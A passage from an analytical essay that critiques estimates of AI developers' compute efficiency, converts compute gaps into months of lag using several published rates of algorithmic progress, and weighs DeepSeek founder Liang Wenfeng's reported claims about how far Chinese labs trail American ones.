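$$M = 10^{\,\nu/\beta_c}$$

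The same slope can convert a difference in score between two models into a difference in compute. On MMLU-Pro, V3's lead over Llama is 0.52 in log-odds after correcting for guessing, which corresponds to a 4.6-fold difference in compute. Multiplying this by the 11.5-fold difference in actual compute gives an efficiency multiplier of 53, compared with about 4 for the same two models on the Pile.

Compute was the main reason the best models improved. Between Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 of that to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developers, while GPT-4.5's own model effect lowered it by 1.3. They conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation and developers about 14%,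 while almost half remains unexplained.

In this analysis, DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer differ even more. After the researchers remove developer and period effects, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

### Testing the fourfold claim

The paper publishes the coefficients for all ten major developers, so readers can work out the other factors and compare them with DeepSeek's:

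| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Factor over small developers | Ratio to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5 | 4.6 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13.4 | 5.9 |
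| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 27 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 62 | 27 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are between 2.7 and 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, with a geometric mean of 3.6. The mean is close to Liang's fourfold gap, though probably by chance.

The standard errors are very large. If the errors for OpenAI and DeepSeek are independent, one standard error either side of 4.6 gives a range of 0.6 to 38. That range includes both DeepSeek being more efficient than OpenAI and DeepSeek being far behind. The errors may partly cancel in the ratio because both depend on the same slope, but the paper doesn't include the figures needed to calculate that.

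The ratios also change when the researchers fit the equation to fewer models:

| Models in the regression | OpenAI / DeepSeek | Google / DeepSeek | Anthropic / DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 122 from major developers | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| The 61 of those with the most compute | 4.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

DeepSeek is behind in all nine comparisons, by 10% to 4.6-fold. The rest of the developer table is a further reason for doubt because, taken literally, it makes the Chinese start-up 01.AI twice as efficient as OpenAI and ten times as efficient as DeepSeek.

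### Compute figures that may be wrong

The regression needs a compute figure for every model, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish one for their best models. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used parameter and token counts estimated by the website LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain.

GPT-4.5 shows how large the errors could be. The paper estimates its training compute at 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (10<sup>27.6</sup>). If OpenAI got 400 trillion operations per second from each chip, as Meta did, 100,000 chips would have needed more than three years to do that much computation, so the estimate is almost certainly much too high. If it is ten times too high, GPT-4.5 is ten times as efficient as the regression assumes, and compute contributed about 2.1 instead of 2.9 to the rise in log-odds since Llama 2 70B.

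Errors of this kind don't necessarily average out. If one source overestimates all of a company's models in the same way, the whole error ends up in that company's effect. Other estimation methods also give wide ranges. If an outsider knows that a company used 25,000 to 50,000 chips for 60 to 100 days at 30% to 45% utilisation, and that each chip has a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the total could be anywhere from 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is a fivefold range, wider than the gap Liang described. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's o1 at 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but calls the second number a speculative guess. For that number, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training took little compute.

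Mertens and colleagues also seem to overestimate the compute of DeepSeek-V3, which is public. They list it at 10<sup>25.8</sup> FLOP, about 18 times too high. Their figure matches the 6ND rule applied to all 671 billion parameters instead of only the active ones. By their count, V3 took 1.6 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, but it took less than a tenth as much.

This error could be enough to erase DeepSeek's deficit. The paper doesn't report how many of DeepSeek's models are mixture-of-experts models. If half of DeepSeek's models have compute figures ten times too high, correcting them would raise its factor from 2.3 to about 7. OpenAI would then be only 1.5 times as efficient as DeepSeek, Anthropic would be 1.2 times as efficient, and Google would be slightly less efficient. Other companies' factors would also rise if their sparse models have the same problem.

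The error also weakens the paper's main check on its conclusion. When the researchers removed the 16 guessed models, V3 became the top model of the last period, and compute still appeared to explain most of the improvement, 1.5 of a total rise in log-odds of about 1.8. If only active parameters are counted, V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which adds less than 0.5 at the published slope. This figure is provisional, because a corrected regression would have a different slope, but the estimate that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance needs to be recalculated.

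### One test and one number per company

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and developers can improve a model's score on it without much pretraining compute. V3 scored 64.4 before post-training and 75.9 afterwards, though part of the difference may come from how DeepSeek asked the questions. The regression uses the second score. The improvement is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in compute on the regression's slope, but post-training took only 0.2% of V3's chip hours. A company that is good at post-training will therefore look as if it pretrains efficiently.

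Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark. Compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of individual models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

The highest developer factors belong to companies with many small models, which take little compute to tune and retrain until the scores look good. Distillation also raises these factors. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. In the regression, Minitron reaches a rescaled score of 15% with 50 times less compute than the first model to do so, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger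 model. Some of Nvidia's 62-fold advantage therefore comes from compute that the regression doesn't count.

The models on the leaderboard aren't independent. 770 of them derive from 211 base models, and each fine-tuned version gets the token count of its base model. Adding a thousand more fine-tuned versions of Llama would make the dataset much larger but add little information about pretraining efficiency.

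The regression also estimates a single effect for each developer over the two and a half years. If a company was fourfold behind in 2023 and had caught up by 2025, the estimate might be a twofold gap, which would be wrong for both years. The researchers had too few models to estimate effects that change over time. This limitation matters especially for DeepSeek, which made large changes to its architecture between its first models and V3.

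The slope used to convert a difference in log-odds into compute depends on the sample. Among major developers, it was 1.096 for models with less compute than the median and 0.467 for those with more. A difference of 0.5 in log-odds therefore corresponds to a factor of 2.9 in compute in the first group and 12 in the second.

The researchers also tried using quarters instead of longer periods, replacing the periods with a smooth trend, and changing the shape of the curve that links scores to compute. The results were similar each time. These tests are useful, but they all use the same compute figures, so they can't detect errors in those figures.

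### A fourfold gap among models that differ 41-fold

Even with perfect compute data, a gap of four would be hard to see. If the model effects follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 2.56 standard deviations. A 41-fold spread then corresponds to a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\log_{10} 41}{2.56} \approx 0.63$$

or a factor of about 4.3. A fourfold gap between two companies is slightly smaller than the typical difference between one model and its own company's average.

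If company A is four times as efficient as company B and we compare one randomly chosen model from each, B's model will still look more efficient about a quarter of the time. Comparing a single pair, such as V3 and Llama, can therefore easily put the companies in the wrong order, though an 11-fold difference is harder to explain by chance than a twofold one.

Averaging over several models helps, but it takes about 17 independent models from each company to have an 80% chance of detecting a fourfold gap at the usual 95% confidence level. Detecting a twofold gap takes nearly 70. The ten major developers in the study have 122 models in total, or about 12 each, and the closed companies have fewer usable ones. The leading developers release only a few new base models a year, so more data won't solve this quickly.

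Reducing the spread would be more effective than waiting. An analyst could compare only base models of similar size and date, test them all with the same software, and treat distilled models separately. If that cut the spread between the 90th and 10th percentiles from 41-fold to 5-fold, about three models from each company would be enough to detect a fourfold gap.

### Repeating the exercise with a combined score

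A score that combines many benchmarks would make it harder for a company to look efficient just by doing well on one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the obvious candidate. It places models on a common scale even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks, and it has no fixed maximum, so the equation wouldn't need log-odds. Epoch AI publishes a table of American and Chinese models with columns for training compute, ECI score and the score's confidence interval. A similar Epoch AI table compares open and closed models and includes releases up to May 2026.

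The regression would keep the same form, with the ECI score as the dependent variable. The analyst should count active parameters and add the compute for reinforcement learning, which Mertens and colleagues could largely ignore because they left out reasoning models. Models with wide confidence intervals should get less weight. For each closed model, the analyst could draw thousands of compute values from a plausible range instead of using a single figure, run the regression on each draw, and report how much the developer effects vary. Leaving out one model at a time would show whether a single unusual release accounts for a company's result.

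The missing compute figures would remain the main obstacle. For example, Epoch's table gives GPT-5.2 Pro an ECI score of about 152 but no training compute. An analyst must either guess the compute for such models or leave out the companies that matter most for Liang's claim.

A combined score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On software engineering alone, Astra had 164 and Fable 167. Astra therefore led by 2 points on the combined score but trailed by 3 on software engineering, a difference of 5 points. If a tenfold increase in compute were worth 10 points (an invented figure), 5 points would correspond to a factor of about 3.2 in compute, nearly as large as the gap the analyst is trying to measure.

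For open models, an analyst could also replace the developer's name with the choices the developer disclosed. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) adds features of the architecture and training data to model size and token count, which improves predictions of benchmark scores by a relative 3% to 28%. It also finds that a training mix with 15% to 25% code is a good compromise between language and coding tasks. This approach can suggest why one company is more efficient than another, which a developer effect can't. It works only for companies that publish their architecture and data, which excludes the leading closed labs.

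## Converting a compute gap into months

A compute multiplier is hard to picture, so people often restate it as a delay. The conversion requires knowing how fast training methods improve.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor g every year, and a challenger needs m times as much compute as the leader. The challenger's methods are then as efficient as the leader's were t years ago, where g<sup>t</sup> = m. Taking logarithms gives

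$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

For a fourfold gap and threefold yearly progress, t is 1.386/1.099 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. On that basis, Liang's figure put the best Chinese methods of July 2024 level with the best foreign methods of about April 2023. If methods improved 60-fold a year, the same gap would be only four months. The lag in months for several gaps and rates is:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Twofold gap | Fourfold gap | Tenfold gap |
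|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 16 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 60 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

### A leader that keeps moving

The formula gives a lag, not a date for catching up. If both labs improve threefold a year, the challenger reaches the leader's present efficiency in 15 months, but by then the leader is fourfold ahead again. To close the gap, the challenger has to improve faster than the leader:

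$$t_{\text{close}} = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g_{\text{challenger}} - \ln g_{\text{leader}}}$$

A challenger that improves fourfold a year needs 4.8 years to close a fourfold compute gap with a leader that improves threefold a year. If the challenger improves sixfold a year instead, it needs two years.

The challenger can also buy more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. If the challenger's compute grows that fast while its methods improve threefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and

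$$t = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln (3 \times 5)} \approx 0.51 \text{ years}$$

A challenger that starts with as much compute as the leader but uses it a quarter as efficiently can match the leader's current model in about 6 months. If it also starts with only a tenth of the leader's compute, it is 40-fold behind in effective compute and needs about 16 months. In either case, the leader will probably have a better model by then.

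### Estimates of the yearly rate

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that, across the study's 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, it took 8.4 months on average for better methods to cut the pretraining compute behind a given result in half. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months per halving, a fourfold gap is two halvings, or about 17 months, slightly more than the 15 months implied by threefold a year.

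The study assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time, as its lead author, Anson Ho, acknowledges in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. This is a problem for the conversion, which is supposed to measure differences in software between labs. Ho also cites Whitfill's argument that, because of this assumption, true growth might be as much as nine times slower. In that extreme case, 15 months would become more than 11 years.

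A later study with Ho as lead author, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measures capability instead of loss. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model and relates the score S to training compute C:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from 12 models in three generations of Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 points a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year. At that rate, a fourfold compute gap equals about 9 months of progress.

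This estimate has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a yearly factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Using only the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not they were the most capable, gives about 9 instead of 6.

The same equation can avoid part of this problem. A fourfold loss of efficiency sets a model back by k ln 4, or about 0.23 points. The best models have gained 0.55 points a year from more compute and better methods together, so 0.23 points is about 5 months of progress. The answer varies only between 3.6 and 6 months when k is taken from each Llama generation in turn, because this calculation doesn't have to separate better methods from more compute. The 5-month estimate is also close to the 6 months from 15-fold growth in effective compute. About half a year is probably the best-supported estimate of how far a fourfold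 efficiency gap alone would set back a lab's models.

A third estimate comes from a regression by Mertens and colleagues, in which shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly factor is roughly 3.4. That figure describes typical progress, and the same dataset gives higher rates for the least compute any model used to reach a given score. For a rescaled score of 15%, that minimum fell 50-fold among major developers from the start of the data to the end, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. If each fall took two years, the yearly factors are about 7 and 90. The compute figure for at least one mixture-of-experts model is also too high, which would make recent progress look slower than it was.

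### Sixteenfold or sixtyfold?

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. The highest well-known estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. Scher used scores from Artificial Analysis and compute estimates from Epoch AI for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several score levels, he picked the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. An average of the slopes, weighted by Scher's own judgement, gives about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold.

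In the online discussion of the post, a critic objected that the result depended on a few large, inefficient models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic argued that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, so the next model to match them would inevitably seem much more efficient. Scher repeated the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the objection. For a fourfold gap, leaving the two models out changes the lag by about ten days.

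Other objections are harder to answer. Developers tune recent models more closely to benchmarks, and reasoning models do more computing per answer, which a count of training compute misses. The slopes for individual score levels also ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so a fourfold gap could equal anything from less than two months to two years. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI's essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year's improvement would be 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million-fold, but the gap mostly reflects differences between xAI's and OpenAI's methods at the time, rather than how fast either company was improving.

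Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. The critic agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. Scher also included distilled models, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out of its main estimate. Including them makes sense only for a challenger that can train on the leader's outputs, since the leader has nobody to copy.

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, including progress in post-training, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets only about 2.5-fold, but his main one measures the cost of running models, not training them.

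| Source | What improves | Yearly factor | Fourfold gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Pooled efficiency, mainly in running models | 2.5 | 18 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 | 15 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | About 3.4 | 14 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability frontier, without distilled models | 6 | 9 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 | 7 |
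| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a given score | 16 to 60 | 4 to 6 |

Researchers who need a rate for other purposes find the same range of estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold.

The gap itself is also uncertain. If each of Liang's two factors could be between 1.3x and 3x, the combined gap could be between about 1.7x and 9x. With Ho's range of 2x to 50x for yearly progress, the lag could be anywhere from less than 2 months to more than 3 years.

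### What the yearly rates contain

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, that these rates mix several kinds of progress that behave differently. Excluding the transformer and the better balance between parameters and tokens, he puts improvements to the core learning algorithm (architecture, optimiser, tokeniser and the like) at less than tenfold since 2018. That is about 30% a year. At that rate, a fourfold gap would equal 5.3 years of progress.

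According to Byrnes, most of the threefold yearly rate comes from scale. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, so a study that compares ever larger models shows an efficiency gain every year, even if nobody improves the transformer.

Byrnes also disputes Amodei's guess that progress is about fourfold a year, a rate at which a fourfold gap equals 12 months. Over seven years, that compounds to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds implausible for algorithms alone. He suspects double counting. If a lab buys more chips, its utilisation may drop from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers who then achieve a 1.5-fold gain have only restored utilisation to 60%. Anyone who counts both the new chips and the 1.5-fold gain counts part of the growth twice. Byrnes's explanation of Amodei's figure is a guess, and he admits that he has never trained a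 language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. But the risk of double counting applies to any rate that includes hardware utilisation.

Ho reaches a similar conclusion in the Epoch AI essay. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough for that. He thinks better data, including text written by other models, accounts for much of the difference, and effects of scale for much of the rest. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Models also improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale. But Ho isn't sure that data and scale explain enough of the difference, since some studies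 find very fast progress even without distilled models.

A challenger may be behind in only architecture, training dynamics or data, and each may improve at a different rate. If architecture and training dynamics together improve by 30% a year, as Byrnes thinks, Liang's twofold gap in them equals 2.6 years of worldwide progress. A twofold gap in data could equal much less time, but data has no reliable separate rate. Ho and his coauthors tried to split progress between more efficient use of data and more efficient use of parameters, but small changes to the fit could reverse which one appeared to contribute more.

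The conversion gives absurd results when the rate of progress is very low. Tadepalli lists a logarithmic rate of only 0.09 a year, or about 9%, for gains since 2012 that don't depend on scale. At that rate, a fourfold gap would equal about 15 years. No challenger has to wait that long, because it can adopt methods that others took years to find. It needs only the time to learn about each method and make it work.

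### Why gaps close

Techniques spread fastest through publication. A challenger can read the technical reports of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Nvidia, inspect open models and test their designs on its own data. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers or talk to one another. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that knowing something is possible can speed up imitation, as runners are said to have found after the first four-minute mile.

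The essay's best-documented example involves AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half the compute. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI released o1, several labs followed within months, some with several times less training compute.

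Training on a leader's outputs, known as distillation, also helps. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Smaller student models retain less of the leader's ability. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%.

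Methods can also reach the leading lab through most of these routes, since it can read a challenger's papers and hire its researchers. If both labs adopt an improvement that doubles their efficiency, the gap between them doesn't change. The gap narrows only when the challenger adopts a method that the leader already has or that helps the challenger more.

### Why gaps last

The leading American labs keep much of their work secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, notes that a frontier company may withhold its data and algorithms, and that some of its innovations may work only with its own combination of models, chips and software. This could slow catch-up considerably, but the paper predicts that followers will keep narrowing the gap over the long run as long as the whole field shares at least some progress.

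A challenger may also know about a method without knowing whether it works at scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small models but not in large ones. Finding out which ones work at scale takes experiments, and a leader with ten times the compute can run many more of them. Even a challenger that knows the right recipe still has to train the model. If that takes three months, as *Keeping up with the GPTs* supposes, the leader gains three months, which is nearly as long as the four-month lag at 60-fold yearly progress.

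Leading labs can also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high even when adjusted for the cost of living. This helps these labs attract the people most likely to find the next improvement or bring it from a competitor.

Ho concludes in the essay that more efficient methods probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. He says the evidence is limited, and he doesn't rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. But OpenAI, which made the reasoning-model breakthrough, is one of the labs with the most compute.

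### The compute needed to find an idea

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute it takes to find a better method. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some inherited from earlier versions of those models. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

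The innovations often took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Eight modern H100 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, could do that in three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently. Some of these still needed many chips for testing. For example, ZeRO, a way of dividing the data structures used to train a model among chips, was tested on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

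Barnett also found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

The first conclusion is stronger than the second. The catalogue counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. It leaves out failed attempts, the earlier research behind the idea, and later tests in larger models, which often take far more compute. It also leaves out anything closed labs have kept secret, and these labs have the most compute for experiments. The catalogue shows that small experiments can be enough to introduce a good idea, but a challenger also has to tell good ideas apart from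 the ones that don't work.

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of training, experimental compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about a month of training on 1,000 H100s. A lab whose compute grows fivefold a year can keep up with that trend, but a lab with a fixed supply of chips will be able to test fewer and fewer new ideas.

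### When the conversion misleads

Converting a compute gap into months assumes that the gap is the same at every scale. If the leader's methods gain more from additional compute than the challenger's, a twofold gap in small models may be fourfold in large ones. At threefold yearly progress, the lag would then be about 15 months rather than 8.

It also treats copied progress like progress from a lab's own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the two separately. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining capability gap each month. In Gan's example that share is 10.6%, so diffusion alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months. It would never close the gap completely, because the amount it closes each month shrinks with the gap.

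In this example, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The six and 12 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the 81% to them. The numbers therefore illustrate, rather than measure, how a challenger can stay six months behind a leader for years and then slow down sharply once it has nothing left to copy. With the leader's compute and the same six-month lag, Gan's follower catches up in 4.4 months, because it makes much more of its progress through its own research.

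## Judging the gap between Chinese and American labs

A lab whose models are a year behind the leader's, but were trained with far less compute, may have methods that are better, worse or equally good. To find out which, an analyst needs to know how long the lag is, how much compute each side used and how much work each side's chips can do. For China and the United States, people disagree about all three. The fullest set of figures comes from a leaked transcript of Liang talking to investors.

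### The investor meeting of May 2026

In late May 2026, DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang had answered investors' questions in a meeting of nearly four hours, dated 20 May in the transcript that began to circulate in July. Zhang reported at the time that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript. However, 李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that institutions that invested in DeepSeek vouched for both the meeting and the content.

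The exact wording is less trustworthy. According to the editor's note in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), the text is a speech-recognition transcript that an AI tidied up. It doesn't separate the speakers, and names and numbers may be wrong.

The main figures are in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations. Liang puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalents", meaning chips as powerful as Nvidia's Hopper generation. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, so they probably did little to train V4, which DeepSeek had already released. He sees a large gap in resources but almost none in people. In Zhang's account he goes further, attributing every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power.

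The length of the lag is uncertain. In a single passage, Liang gives it as 12 months, as 12 to 18 months, as 6 to 12 months and, "simply put", as two years. He adds that DeepSeek did this with a twentieth of the American compute. His estimates of the lag may differ because he was thinking aloud or comparing different things, or because the software transcribed him incorrectly. Zhang reports a lag of 12 to 18 months, while Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports six to 18.

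The one-twentieth figure is also unclear. Zhang takes it as a comparison with leading American companies, whereas the summary in 虎嗅网 puts DeepSeek one order of magnitude below the leading American level. The figure could refer to all the chips a company has or only to the compute behind its latest model. Liang's remarks on model size offer a rough check. He believes that the largest models activate about 800 billion parameters per token, compared with tens of billions for the best Chinese ones, a gap that Zhang rounds to tenfold. Ten times the active parameters means ten times the training compute if the number of training tokens stays the same, and a hundred times if it grows in proportion. A twentyfold gap fits within that range, but the range is wide, and Liang is guessing at model sizes that developers keep secret.

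Some of Liang's own answers point to causes other than compute. When an investor asked about post-training, he said the gap was mainly in high-quality data annotation, according to the translation in The Low Down. He said American labs had started earlier, while Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. He described the bottleneck as time rather than money or chips, and expected Chinese labs to have the problem largely under control within a year. In another answer, he said DeepSeek couldn't afford as much annotation as its American competitors and that half of its core researchers were labelling data.

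This differs from his diagnosis in 2024, when he described a fourfold gap in efficiency. He was now speaking to people whose money would buy chips, so he had a reason to emphasise a shortage that money could reduce, though he may also be right.

### From a lag to an efficiency gap

Suppose the challenger's best model today is as good as the leader's best model of t years ago. The leader now uses R times as much training compute as the challenger. Every year, the leader's training compute grows by a factor of c and its methods become g times as efficient.

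The leader's model of t years ago took 1/c<sup>t</sup> of the compute the leader uses today, and the challenger matched it with 1/R. The challenger is therefore R/c<sup>t</sup> times as efficient as the leader was then. The leader's methods have since improved by a factor of g<sup>t</sup>, so the challenger's efficiency relative to the leader's today is

$$e = \frac{R}{c^{\,t}\,g^{\,t}}$$

This example assumes Liang's twentyfold compute gap, fivefold yearly growth in compute, threefold yearly progress in efficiency and a lag of 12 months. A year ago, the leader needed a fifth of its present compute to train the model that the challenger has just matched. The challenger used a twentieth of the leader's present compute, which is a quarter of what the leader needed. The challenger is therefore four times as efficient as the leader was a year ago. The leader's efficiency has tripled since then,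 so the challenger is about 1.3 times as efficient as the leader is now.

With a longer lag, the result reverses:

| Lag | Challenger's efficiency at threefold yearly progress | Challenger's efficiency at sixfold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.2 times better | 3.7 times better |
| 12 months | 1.3 times better | 1.5 times worse |
| 15 months | 1.5 times worse | 3.5 times worse |
| 18 months | 2.9 times worse | 8.2 times worse |
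| 24 months | 11 times worse | 45 times worse |

All five lags fall within the range Liang gave in one passage. Depending on which lag is used, DeepSeek would be anywhere from five times as efficient as the American frontier to 45 times less efficient.

The two sides are equally efficient when the lag is

$$t_0 = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (c\,g)}$$

which is 13 months at threefold progress and just under 11 months at sixfold. Liang's account is therefore consistent with itself. If DeepSeek's methods were exactly as good as the best American ones and it had a twentieth of the compute, its models would be about 13 months behind, close to the lower end of the 12 to 18 months that Zhang reports. But a fourfold disadvantage in efficiency would lengthen the lag only to about 19 months, which is hardly outside the range either.

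The result is very sensitive to the inputs. At threefold progress, each month of lag changes it by about 25%, and three months change it by a factor of two, as does a twofold error in the compute ratio. Equal efficiency would correspond to a lag of about 10 months if the leader used only ten times as much compute, and about 20 months if it used a hundred times as much.

The calculation also combines every factor other than the amount of training compute into one number. A shortage of annotated data makes a lab look inefficient even if it pretrains its models as well as anyone, while training on a rival's outputs makes a lab look more efficient.

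### How far behind are Chinese models?

Other estimates of the lag are mostly shorter than Liang's. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View give two in a May 2026 article, translated into Chinese as 虎嗅网's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, put Chinese models eight months behind, while DeepSeek put them three to six months behind on benchmarks. Zhang, however, reports that three to six months is the lag DeepSeek hopes to reach. The company may well be closer to the frontier on benchmarks than in the abilities Liang had in mind when he spoke to investors.

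Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave a similar figure in July, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. He said that China might be only four months behind in developing models, according to 世界新聞網's *梁文鋒：中國產AI晶片產能不夠 還落後美國2年*. He was commenting on one strong new model rather than measuring the gap. He also said that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, and that OpenAI still had a huge advantage from investing early in compute and research.

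Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the shortest estimate, a lag of two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. It cites the rankings of OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models there were Chinese. But popularity depends on price as well as ability, and Epoch AI calls these rankings misleading because most Claude users probably don't access it through OpenRouter.

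Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models on its capabilities index and found that Chinese companies had not fallen far behind. It also compared open and closed models and found that the open ones lag by a roughly constant amount of time. The two comparisons overlap, because Chinese companies make many of the leading open models. Neither comparison supports the idea that the lag has shrunk from a year to a couple of months.

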